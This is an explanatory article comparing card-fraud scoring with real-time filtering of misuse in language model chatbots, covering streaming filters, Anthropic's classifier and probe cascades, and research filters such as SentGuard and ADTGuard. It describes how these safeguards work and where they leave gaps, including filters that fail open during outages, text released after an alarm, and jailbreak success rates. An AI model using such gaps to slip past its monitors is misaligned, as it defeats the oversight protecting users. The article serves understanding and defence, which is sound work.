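# What card fraud scoring teaches about filtering language model misuse in real time

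## How a card payment and a language model request are checked

In card fraud scoring, banks and card networks estimate how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent and use that estimate to approve or decline it while the customer waits. They have used trained statistical models for this since the early 1990s. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, took up a comparable task much later. Some people ask these programs for help with fraud, weapons or abuse, so the companies screen requests and answers with automated filters, which also have to work while the user waits.

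Card fraud scoring has three decades of practice behind it, so it is an obvious place to look for ideas about filtering language model misuse. But a practice carries over only if the conditions that make it work in payments also hold for language models. For instance, fraud teams can retrain their scoring models on past mistakes because cardholders complain about purchases they never made. Before retraining a language model filter the same way, a team has to work out who would complain about a harmful answer, and to whom. The same test applies to every other practice, from the order of the checks to the point at which a system blocks.

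### The path of an online purchase

Suppose a customer buys an $80 pair of shoes from an online shop by typing in a credit card number. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer. The shop uses a bank or processing firm, the acquirer, to accept card payments. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and the acquirer.

The shop's website sends the card details to a payment gateway, which links the shopping basket to the card processing network (Lloyds Bank, *How online payments work*, 2025). The request then goes to the acquirer, the network and the issuer, in that order. The issuer checks the customer's balance or credit line (Visa, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025). Herbst-Murphy's *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (2013), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper based on a briefing by Mastercard, also lists checks that the card is valid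 and the account is open and in good standing, along with anti-fraud controls at various points on the route. An online shop can't inspect the card or take a signature, so the customer often supplies the three-digit code from the back instead.

The issuer approves or declines the payment and sends its answer back to the shop, all within seconds (Visa, 2026). This real-time decision is called the authorization. Visa alone processed 258 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year, or roughly 700 million a day.

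No money has moved yet. If the issuer approves, it places a hold of $80 on the customer's credit line. The shop stores the approval and later sends it to the acquirer in a batch with its other sales, typically at least once a day. The network sorts these records and works out what each issuer owes and each acquirer should receive, a step called clearing. The banks then settle by paying one another a single net sum for the day's business. The issuer drops the hold and posts the purchase to the customer's account. Herbst-Murphy reports that most shops receive their money within 24 hours of submitting their sales. Most purchases with a PIN combine authorization and clearing in one message, but the banks still settle afterwards.

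Both banks keep part of the price. The issuer pays the acquirer the price minus an interchange fee, and the acquirer pays the shop the price minus a merchant discount.

Because settlement comes after approval, declining a fraudulent payment at authorization stops it before any bank has paid out money. A customer who disputes the purchase later may still get it reversed through a chargeback, but by then the money has to be returned.

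### Who scores and who decides

More than one party computes a risk score for the $80 purchase. The shop can score the order before sending the request, using a tool such as Visa's Decision Manager. If the shop sends the request on, the network adds its own score. Visa says its product for this, Visa Advanced Authorization, evaluates up to 400 attributes of each payment. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* (2024) describes an equivalent that scores payments from 001 (most fit for approval) to 998 (least fit) and includes a reason code to give the issuer some context.

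The issuer receives these network scores along with the authorization request. Visa's system sends the codes as well as the score so that issuers can make better informed decisions, according to its patent application, *Method and system for providing advanced authorization* (Bruesewitz, 2005).

Issuers also have their own scores. Most use Falcon, a program that the American credit-scoring company FICO now sells, according to a Gartner analyst in American Banker's *Visa Adds More Risk Models To Its Fraud-Risk Authorization System*. Network and issuer scores can run side by side. Visa's processing service for issuers applies both its own model and Falcon to every transaction, according to Visa's *Multilayered fraud defenses*. Newer companies build the score into the platform on which they issue cards. *Marqeta adds AI risk score to tackle payment fraud* (Williams, 2026) describes a score that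 weighs more than 300 attributes. Marqeta's customers can combine it with their existing rules to approve, decline or review a payment.

The network's score is usually advisory. Visa shares it with the cardholder's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or flags it for a follow-up with the customer. To do this at scale, the bank writes rules in advance. A rule might decline any payment that has a very high score and comes from a country where the customer has never shopped, but allow a payment with the same score at a familiar supermarket. Visa's rule-writing tool offers more than 70 such transaction parameters. Leaving the decision to the bank makes sense because Visa issues no cards, extends no credit and bears no credit risk on cardholders' accounts.

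In some cases, the issuer lets the network make or change the decision. When an issuer's computers go offline, Visa can approve or decline payments for it, and Visa (2020) described a model that imitates the issuer by learning from the cardholder's past transactions. In Visa's own simulation, the model made the same decision as the issuer 95 percent of the time. Because that figure measures agreement with the issuer, a model that scored well would also reproduce the issuer's mistakes. Mastercard (2025) went further with a service that lets issuers set decision criteria on the network. An issuer can choose to have Mastercard answer for it, or review and modify its decision before the shop receives it.

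### Network scoring since the 1990s

Before trained models, a cashier searched a thick printed book of stolen card numbers or telephoned a call centre for approval, according to PaymentsJournal. Neural networks changed this by learning from large numbers of past payments, both honest and fraudulent, to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. The software company HNC introduced Falcon in September 1992, and PR Newswire's *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud* (1993) announced a joint plan to score every authorization on Visa's network. Visa's Cardholder Risk Identification System started in 1993. According to American Banker's *How Visa built out its fraud-fighting tech with machine learning*, the program saved the first 15 issuers $20 million in its first year, and Visa renamed it Visa Advanced Authorization in 2004.

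Visa says it began analyzing payments in real time with neural networks in 1993. However, American Banker's *Visa to expand fraud detection system* (1994) reports that although issuers could base authorizations on a score for each transaction, the system sent its alerts to an electronic mailbox up to eight times a day, and bank staff then telephoned the cardholder. Visa announced Advanced Authorization in June 2005, after a year of quiet use. An analyst quoted in *Visa Sets Antifraud-System Upgrade* (Bank and Clark, 2005) singled out real-time scoring as the big difference from earlier systems. Much of the early scoring therefore probably helped banks stop a thief's later purchases more than the first one. By 2019, more than 8,000 financial institutions in 129 countries used Advanced Authorization.

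### The path of a chatbot request

A chatbot request involves fewer parties than a card payment. When a user types in a question about chemistry, a classifier first checks the question itself. A classifier is a trained model that assigns a label or a risk score. The system blocks the request if it appears to seek forbidden help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The system's written rules list permitted subjects, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted ones, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. The classifiers learn to tell the two apart largely from examples that a language model generates from those rules.

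If the question passes, the model begins to answer. It generates one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the user sees the answer as it is generated. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, so its answer may be a refusal. This safeguard is part of the model itself, unlike a filter, which is separate.

Some users try to get around a model's trained refusals with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection an outer layer of classifiers adds by checking both the question and the answer. They used jailbreak attempts that sought chemical weapons information and that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14 percent of these attempts, and the system with classifiers refused more than 95 percent. The test used only jailbreak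 attempts, so the 14 percent does not measure how often the model refuses plain harmful requests. Both figures date from early 2025.

The second classifier in that system checks the answer. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a set level. A card issuer decides once, using a finished payment record, whereas the output classifier scores an unfinished answer repeatedly, and the system cannot take back text the user has already read. Stopping the answer promptly therefore matters as much as scoring it accurately. In a trial with invited testers, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

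A provider can also review requests after answering them. Microsoft, which hosts language models for other businesses, runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of classifiers, and separately monitors its service for content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms. A later review can cover many requests from the same account and lead the provider to warn the customer or close the account, but it can't stop an answer the user has already received.

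Often a single company trains the model, scores the request and decides what happens to it, so there is no exact equivalent of the split between card network and issuer. Microsoft's arrangement comes closest. Its customers build their own applications on the service and, for certain models, can adjust the filters separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so it leaves part of the testing to these customers.

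### Counting the errors

Both kinds of system act when the risk score exceeds a threshold. Any threshold will produce some wrong decisions. A false positive, usually called a false decline in payments, is a legitimate payment or request that the system blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a fraudulent payment or harmful request that the system lets through. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments or requests that are fraudulent or harmful. The counts below are invented, for 100,000 payments or requests with a base rate of 0.1 percent.

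| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent or harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 400 (false positives) | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 480 | 99,520 | 100,000 |

This imaginary check catches 80 percent of the bad cases and blocks 0.4 percent of the legitimate ones. But five out of every six cases it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate cases outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one. A "false positive rate" can therefore mean 0.4 percent or 83 percent, depending on whether the writer divides the 400 blocked legitimate cases by all legitimate cases or by all blocked ones. A higher threshold would move cases in both rows out of the blocked column, so there would be fewer false positives and more misses.

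Published fraud rates for cards are close to the invented base rate, but they do not always measure the same thing. Bank and Clark put Visa USA's rate in 2005 at five cents per $100 of transaction value, or 0.05 percent. Visa's global rate for 2019 was below 0.1 percent, with no indication of whether that was a share of payments or of money. If thieves favour expensive goods, the fraudulent share of payments is smaller than the fraudulent share of money.

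The base rate of harmful requests to a language model depends first on how "harmful" is defined. A payment is ordinarily fraudulent if the cardholder did not make it, but the model's provider, or the provider's customer, decides which requests count as harmful. Microsoft's main filters grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity, from safe to high. A customer who counts everything from "low" upwards as harmful will find a higher base rate than one who counts only "high", even if their users write the same things.

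The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested raised the share of refused requests in Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Some of those extra refusals may have stopped harmful requests, so 0.38 points is an upper limit on the false positives that the classifiers added.

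## How much time there is to check

A latency budget is the time a check can take before it delays the answer unacceptably. In card payments, several companies share one budget. Johan Gerber, Mastercard's head of security solutions, puts the total at about 300 milliseconds in VentureBeat's *Mastercard vs. Fraud* (2026). Mastercard has about 50 milliseconds for its own work, which leaves about 250 for everything else in the transaction.

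Other companies quote shorter times, but they start and stop timing at different points. Visa announced in 2019 that it analyzed each payment in about one millisecond. Stripe's *How we built it* describes a fraud system for online shops that takes less than 100 milliseconds to allow a payment, block it or send it for more checks. Security Boulevard's *Fraud Prevention Is a Latency Game* (2026) gives the usual time limit as 50 to 100 milliseconds, including the time to authenticate the user, look up data and run the model. Visa's one millisecond probably covers only the model, so Visa is not necessarily fifty times as fast as Mastercard.

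The system has to stay within its time limit even at the busiest moment of the year. Mastercard processes about 160 billion payments a year, an average of about 5,000 a second, but holiday surges reach 70,000 a second, according to VentureBeat's *What AI builders can learn from fraud models that run in 300 milliseconds*. If each payment takes 50 milliseconds to score, Mastercard is scoring 3,500 at once at that peak rate.

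Better models have to fit the same time limit. In February 2024, Mastercard announced a new version of its fraud score and promised the improvement "in less than 50 milliseconds", according to the press release quoted in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*.

### Work that happens before the payment

Gerber told VentureBeat that Mastercard fits "a year's worth of knowledge" into a single transaction. Rereading a year of purchases for every payment would use up much of the time available to check it, so fraud systems usually keep a running profile of each card and each shop, and update it after every payment.

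Suppose the customer buying the $80 shoes has made 200 earlier purchases for a total of $9,000. The system stores just those two numbers. When the new payment arrives, it looks them up, calculates an average of $45 and gives the model the ratio of the new purchase to that average, which is 1.8. Afterwards it adds one to the count and $80 to the total. Scoring the payment in real time therefore takes a lookup, a little arithmetic and one run of a trained model. If the updates are slow, however, a thief can make several purchases within seconds, before the stored numbers include them.

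Training also happens in advance, and it can take far longer than the decision. Stripe's system, Radar, used to combine an XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, with a deep neural network. The XGBoost model was good at memorizing specific patterns in past payments, while the neural network was better at generalizing to new ones. Stripe wanted to remove the XGBoost model because it slowed retraining and did not work at scale with newer techniques.

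Stripe's fraud system combined a neural network with a second model. Dropping the second model would have lowered recall, the share of fraudulent payments that the system catches, by 1.5 percent, which Stripe's engineers found unacceptable. If Stripe means percentage points, the system would have missed 15 more of every 1,000 fraudulent payments. The engineers also could not just enlarge the neural network, because a network with too many layers may memorize random noise. In mid-2022 they replaced both models with a single neural network divided into branches. Each branch works like a small network, and the system adds their outputs.

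Training time fell by more than 85 percent, to less than two hours, so engineers could run several experiments in a working day. Previously, a single experiment ran late into the night. They also trained the model on ten times as many payments, which improved it further. Customers at the checkout benefit from faster training only indirectly, through a better model that still answers within 100 milliseconds.

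A team that builds a language model filter can also train it in advance, but cannot summarize a request in advance, because the user has only just written it. The closest equivalent to a prepared summary is the computation the language model already does as it processes the text. A probe, which is a very small classifier, can reuse that computation instead of processing the text again.

### The clock for a chatbot answer

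A chatbot user waits for the answer to begin and then for the rest of it to arrive. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both times for an open model with 8 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre chip. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first token took 104 milliseconds. Each later token took about 19 milliseconds, or 53 tokens a second, and an answer of 1,024 tokens took 19.3 seconds in total. The wait for the first token grew with the length of the prompt, from 25 milliseconds for 128 tokens to 203 milliseconds for 2,048.

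These times leave out network delay, and the leading chatbots run on much larger models. Based on these times, a 50-millisecond check of the question that had to finish before the model started would increase the wait for the first token by about half, but the time for the whole answer by less than 0.3 percent.

If a filter has to approve each piece of an answer before the user sees it, a slow filter makes the text arrive in bursts. If the text goes out first, the user may read something the filter later rejects.

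### Filtering before or after release

Microsoft lets its business customers choose between these two arrangements. The default mode is synchronous. As Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes, the service collects each chunk of the answer in a buffer and shows it to the user only after it passes the filters. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately while the filters run alongside, and it stops the stream if they find a violation. Microsoft guarantees that the warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

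An English token averages about four characters, so 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, or 170 words. The time that text spends on the screen before the warning depends on how fast the model generates it. The table assumes a reading speed of four words a second.

| Generation speed | Time to generate 1,000 characters | Words read in that time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 tokens a second | 12.5 seconds | 50 |
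| 80 tokens a second | 3.1 seconds | 12 |
| 320 tokens a second | 0.8 seconds | 3 |

So on a fast model, most of the 170 words are on the screen but still unread when the warning arrives. An application that deletes them at once can keep an ordinary reader from reading much of the harmful text. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers add this step, but developers have to write it themselves. Deletion helps much less if the user has already copied the text or receives it through a program that saves every token.

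In Microsoft's own example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and by the time the copyright filter stops the stream, its warning applies to a stretch of 991 characters. The fault in Anthropic's trial of its classifiers released up to 128 tokens after an alarm, about half as much text as Microsoft's asynchronous mode allows by design. But Anthropic's testers were trying to extract chemical weapons information, while Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

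Amazon's cloud service offers a similar choice. Its default mode also holds chunks back until the scan is complete, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this mode is more accurate but adds some delay. Developers notice the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, says users report that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes slow, chunky text from Microsoft's service. A developer who switches to get smoother text also accepts a later warning, perhaps without considering it.

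### Checking tokens or sentences

A buffer adds less delay if the filter works on one piece of text while the model generates the next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this one sentence at a time. Its filter checks the answer up to the end of the latest sentence, and the user sees a sentence only after it has passed. It checks by sentence because a single token carries too little meaning to judge, and a filter that waits for the complete answer cannot stop it partway.

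Checking each chunk of an answer while the model generates the next one removes most of the delay. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model stops for every check, the delays add up to 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If it keeps going, even at 160 tokens a second it needs 62.5 milliseconds to generate the next ten tokens, so the check finishes first. Only the last check adds delay, for a total of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model generates chunks faster than the filter can check them, and the total delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying stored answers at different speeds, so a busy live service might have longer delays.

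The 36 milliseconds also don't include a wait at the start, because the user sees nothing until the first sentence is complete and checked. For a ten-token sentence, this takes longer than showing the first token immediately, by about half a second at 20 tokens a second and about a tenth of a second at 160.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of harmful answers within their first two sentences. It also flagged 7.41 percent of safe answers at some point, which would be far too many for a public chatbot. By comparison, Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Stripe says it wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. SentGuard's rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because safety test sets contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects, but it can't be calculated from these results.

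Early stopping saves computation as well as improving safety. SentGuard reached its decision on harmful answers after 5 to 27 percent of the text, depending on the test set. The model therefore generated an average of 64 to 451 fewer tokens per answer, which offset some of the computation used by the filter.

ADTGuard, the filter that Wei and colleagues built, is a small add-on of about 16 million parameters that reads the language model's internal activations. It holds back each token until it has scored the answer so far. This adds 2.3 milliseconds per token. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token arrives after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, and a 1,024-token answer takes 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

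A user can still see harmful text even when every token is checked before release. In one of the team's demonstrations, someone asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule a person's weight. The risk score crossed the threshold at token 105, after the user had received four suggestions, and the filter withheld six more. The 104 released tokens took about two seconds to generate, roughly a thousand times the 2.3 milliseconds that one check takes. Most of that delay came from waiting for enough evidence, so a faster filter would not have removed it.

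A team can train a filter to flag harmful answers earlier, but it will then flag more safe answers too. Training data usually labels a whole answer as harmful without marking where the harm begins. When Wei and colleagues treated every token of such an answer as harmful, the ADTGuard filter missed 10 of 533 harmful answers in one test set and flagged 137 of 467 safe ones. When they gradually lowered the risk assigned to the opening tokens during training, it missed 31 harmful answers and flagged 38 safe ones.

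They also compared ADTGuard with a version of SentGuard that they had adapted to their test data, using F1, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. ADTGuard scored about 11 points higher on two test sets, but on those SentGuard ran every ten tokens instead of at the ends of sentences. On the other three, SentGuard ran at sentence ends. There the two filters scored within two points of each other, and SentGuard scored higher on one set. The comparison therefore does not establish that tokens are a better unit than sentences.

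*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast token check but adds a second check before blocking an answer. A token filter may stop an answer at the word "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing one. So when the filter flags an answer, a second model predicts the rest of it, reasons about the whole and classifies it as harmful or safe. The system blocks the answer only if both classify it as harmful.

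With GPT-4o as the protected model, this reduced wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.4 percent, for the original token filter, to 7.2 percent. Successful jailbreaks fell from 17.2 to 12.5 percent. Almost all of the drop in wrongful refusals came from the second opinion, since the rate was still 28.7 percent without it. The drop in jailbreaks came from retraining the token filter. Adding the second opinion raised successful jailbreaks by half a percentage point, presumably because it sometimes overruled a correct alarm.

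Wang and colleagues found that total waiting time was comparable to that of the token filter alone, because the second model works while the answer continues. But the second model may generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Until it finishes, a service has to either hold back the text, which the user will notice, or show text that one filter has already flagged.

### More time to check, fewer ways to undo

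Card payments and chatbot answers both have to be quick, but a chatbot filter has more time than a payment check. A 19-second answer lasts about 64 times as long as Mastercard's whole 300-millisecond payment path, and even a 160-token answer takes three seconds at the same speed. The filter can use nearly all of that time if it keeps up with the text as the model writes it. A payment check can't run alongside its output in this way, because a partial approval is useless.

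A bank or shop can still act after approving a fraudulent payment. While the $80 for the shoes is only a hold, the issuer can contact the customer, and the shop can cancel the order before the shoes leave the warehouse. A chargeback is possible for much longer, but it moves the loss to someone else without recovering the shoes. These options help least with goods that the buyer uses immediately, such as a gift card code. For most other purchases, a slower second check after approval can prevent the loss.

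A chatbot's provider, by contrast, cannot take back text that the user has already read. This matters less for a long technical procedure, because half of it may be useless and a filter that stops it midway can still prevent most of the harm. With a home address or a cruel remark, the first sentence may do all the harm. Holding text back until it has been checked is therefore most justified when a short passage is enough to cause harm.

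Delaying text is also easier than delaying a payment, because the provider's deadline depends largely on how long the user will wait. Microsoft's customers can turn streaming off and wait for the complete answer. If the filter flags the answer, the service normally returns none of it, although in rare cases it returns part of a long one. A company that summarizes documents overnight loses almost nothing by waiting, since nobody is watching the text appear.

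### When the check does not finish

Sometimes a check returns no result because a computer has failed or a network connection is too slow. The system then has to either let the payment or answer through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Card networks have a third option, stand-in processing, in which the network decides for the issuer. For many years Visa did this using fixed rules that the issuer had written.

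These crude rules treated all cards with the same issuer number alike, whatever the customer's history. Issuers also wrote them cautiously because they would not be there to correct mistakes. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that 67 percent of payments went through under the rules, compared with 93 percent when issuers decided themselves. Visa counted 101 million outage payments a year. If the gap applied to all of them, the rules declined about 26 million payments that issuers would have approved.

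Single outages could be much worse. On 15 February 2019, a Canadian processing firm was offline for eight hours, and the stand-in rules declined all 600,000 payments. A month earlier, during a three-hour outage at one of Latin America's largest banks, the stand-in rules declined 200,000 payments and approved only 49 percent. Most of these customers were probably honest, so failing closed blocked many legitimate payments.

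In October 2020 Visa introduced a model trained to imitate an issuer's decisions on payments. It is not a fraud model. Only a small portion of issuers' declines come from suspected fraud, and most are for reasons such as a low balance or a spending limit. Training took more than a week on billions of payments, but the finished model produces decisions in real time. During one European bank's outage, approvals rose by more than 30 percent for payments without the card present and by 20 percent for in-person payments. Visa estimated that the model could cut one American issuer's declines by up to half.

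The model agrees with issuers 95 percent of the time, but a rule that approved every payment would agree with them about 93 percent of the time, because issuers approve 93 percent of payments on average. That rule would also raise approval rates, so higher approval rates don't show that the model is accurate. A better test is whether the model declines the payments that the issuer would have declined.

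Language model filters can fail in the same ways, and Microsoft's fails open. Its documentation, as of November 2025, states that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request will "still complete without content filtering" (Microsoft). The answer arrives with the usual success code and an error message indicating that the filter did not run. An application that ignores this message will show the answer anyway, but a developer can make the application fail closed by checking for the message and withholding the answer.

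Failing open keeps the service running for the great majority of users, who want nothing harmful, but it leaves the model's own training as the only automatic safeguard on unchecked answers. In Anthropic's test, a model with only that safeguard refused 14 percent of jailbreak attempts. For the most dangerous subjects, a provider has good reason to fail closed and accept some complaints during an outage.

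A provider could avoid the choice by training a small backup filter on the main filter's past decisions, much as Visa trained its model on decisions that issuers had made while they were online. The backup would need to run on separate machines so that one fault did not stop both. Agreement with the main filter would be an even poorer measure of quality than agreement with issuers is in payments. If the main filter blocks 480 of every 100,000 requests, a backup that blocks nothing agrees with it 99.5 percent of the time.

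## Cheap checks for all and costly checks for a few

A filter that finishes in time may still cost too much to run on every request. The most accurate filters are language models. Checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one that writes the answers could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

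A cascade avoids most of this cost. It runs a low-compute check on everything and a higher-compute check only on the cases the first one flags as suspicious. Kramár and colleagues trace the method to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a low-compute step quickly threw out most candidates.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of checking a request is:

cost of the cheap check + (share escalated × cost of the costly check)

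Suppose the costly check costs 1 cent per request, the cheap one costs 0.1 cents, and the cheap one escalates 5 percent of requests. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15 cents, which is 85 percent less than running the costly check on every request. Two thirds of that cost comes from the cheap check, because it runs on everything.

The share of attacks that the cascade catches is a product:

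share of attacks escalated × share of escalated attacks that the costly check catches

The counts below are invented and again assume 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The cheap check escalates 90 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Of the escalated requests, the costly check blocks 90 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | Harmful | Legitimate |
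|---|---:|---:|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Escalated | 90 | 4,995 |
| Blocked | 81 | 100 |

The cascade catches 81 percent of the harmful requests. Even a perfect second check could not raise this above 90 percent, because the first check misses the other 10 percent and never passes them on. The first check therefore has to be very sensitive. It can be, because a false alarm there uses only a little more computation and the user may never notice it.

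Screening requests first also makes the second check's blocks more likely to be correct, because about 1.8 percent of the requests that reach it are harmful, 18 times the original base rate. If the second check ran on all 100,000 requests with the same error rates, it would block about 2,000 legitimate ones. The real reduction in wrongly blocked requests is probably smaller than these figures imply, because the legitimate requests that get escalated are the ones that look most like attacks.

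Multiplying the two catch rates gives the cascade's catch rate only if the team measures the second check on attacks that the first one escalated. Suppose a team tests each check separately on the same 100 attacks, and each catches 90. The cascade catches 90 if both checks miss the same ten attacks, but 80 if their misses don't overlap.

### Where payments use a cascade

A card payment also passes through several checks: the network's and issuer's scores, the issuer's rules and, in doubtful cases, a review by staff.

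Most automated checks, however, run on every payment. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a platform that calculates thousands of business rules in tens of milliseconds and runs every transaction through multiple models in parallel. Three models that take 10 milliseconds each need 30 milliseconds in sequence but only 10 in parallel. A strict cascade would save computation but delay suspicious payments, and the whole payment must finish in about 300 milliseconds.

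Payments depend on a cascade mostly for human review. Visa processes roughly 700 million payments a day. If a review took five minutes, checking every payment by hand would require more than 7 million people working eight-hour days. Reviewing one payment in 10,000 would require about 730. Reviewers also usually can't finish within the authorization time, so they are most useful while a shop can still cancel an order or before a thief uses the card again.

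Language model filters use substantial resources much earlier in the process than fraud checks do. A fraud model processes a few hundred attributes of a payment, whereas a filter may have to process thousands of words, and the best filters need a large model to do it. The cascade therefore has to save computation as well as staff time.

### Anthropic's first cascade

In the system that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, one classifier read every question and another read every answer, with no cascade. This added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. An earlier prototype used classifiers as large as the model they protected and refused about 44 percent of Claude's traffic. The team then switched to smaller classifiers, added many more examples of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. These changes reduced the added refusals to the 0.38 percentage points reported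 earlier, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. The first was to evaluate the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The new "exchange classifier" scores the question alone, then each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything before it. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But the system used 50 percent more compute than the previous pair of classifiers, because a larger model now processed the answers.

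The team next tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one was about a third of the size of the larger and used about a third of the compute. The team set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10 percent of traffic to the larger one.

If running the second-stage classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first-stage classifier accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or 77 percent, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

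They also report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the new second-stage classifier and more efficient software around it, which together used three times less compute than the old classifier even without the cascade. That leaves a saving of about 1.8 times for the cascade itself, somewhat less than the 2.3 times that the formula gives. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the gap.

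The classifier that checked every request now accounted for three quarters of the compute, so escalating fewer requests could not save much more. To check every request with less compute, the team turned to a probe.

### How the probe scores an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. It has to compute these numbers anyway to write the answer.

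A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For token number t, the raw score is:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is the constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50 percent, 3 means about 95 percent and −3 means about 5 percent.

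This takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe this simple can give a high score to a single odd word. During training, the team therefore replaced each raw score with the average of the latest 16:

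aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25. The estimated probability of harm is then about 4 percent, whereas the token that scored 8 would give more than 99.9 percent on its own. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that moves part of the way towards each new score, so it stores only one number rather than the last 16.

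The other change deals with the fact that the training labels do not show where in an exchange the harm begins, a problem the developers of ADTGuard also faced. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token counts equally in training, the opening is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50 percent probability of harm.

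Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Training adjusts the probe to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = Σ wₜ × error(y, σ(aₜ))

wₜ = e^(aₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(aₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label, so confident mistakes produce large errors. The weights wₜ add up to 1, and τ controls how much more weight high scores get. The team set τ to 1.

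The table works through an invented exchange with only three positions.

| Position | Score aₜ | Weight wₜ | Error if harmful | Error if harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening | −4 | 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −1 | 1.8% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| End | 3 | 98.1% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Loss with equal weights | | | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| Loss with these weights | | | 0.07 | 3.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to raise the alarm once the harm appeared. Equal weights would still give a high loss, mostly because of the low score on the harmless opening, but the new weights almost remove the opening's effect. If the exchange is harmless, the alarm at the end was false, and the new weights make the loss almost three times as high as equal weights would. This suits a live filter, because a single alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

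The team tested the probe on about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges. Either change alone improved it, and both together worked best. It also did better reading every layer of the model than reading only some. It caught more attacks than the low-compute classifier in the earlier cascade and almost as many as the high-compute one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block answers alone.

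### Combining the two scores

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier reads the text of the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a 33 percent probability of harm. The classifier lowers the probe's estimate of 88 percent, but the probe still contributes to the final score.

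Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the jailbreak exchanges, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. This is plausible, since the probe reads the model's internal computation while the classifier reads the text. Together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Equal weights worked nearly as well in the tests, so the exact weights matter little. But the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe never escalates.

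The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic, and the system refused 0.05 percent. The combined score cleared about 99 percent of the exchanges the probe escalated. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests.

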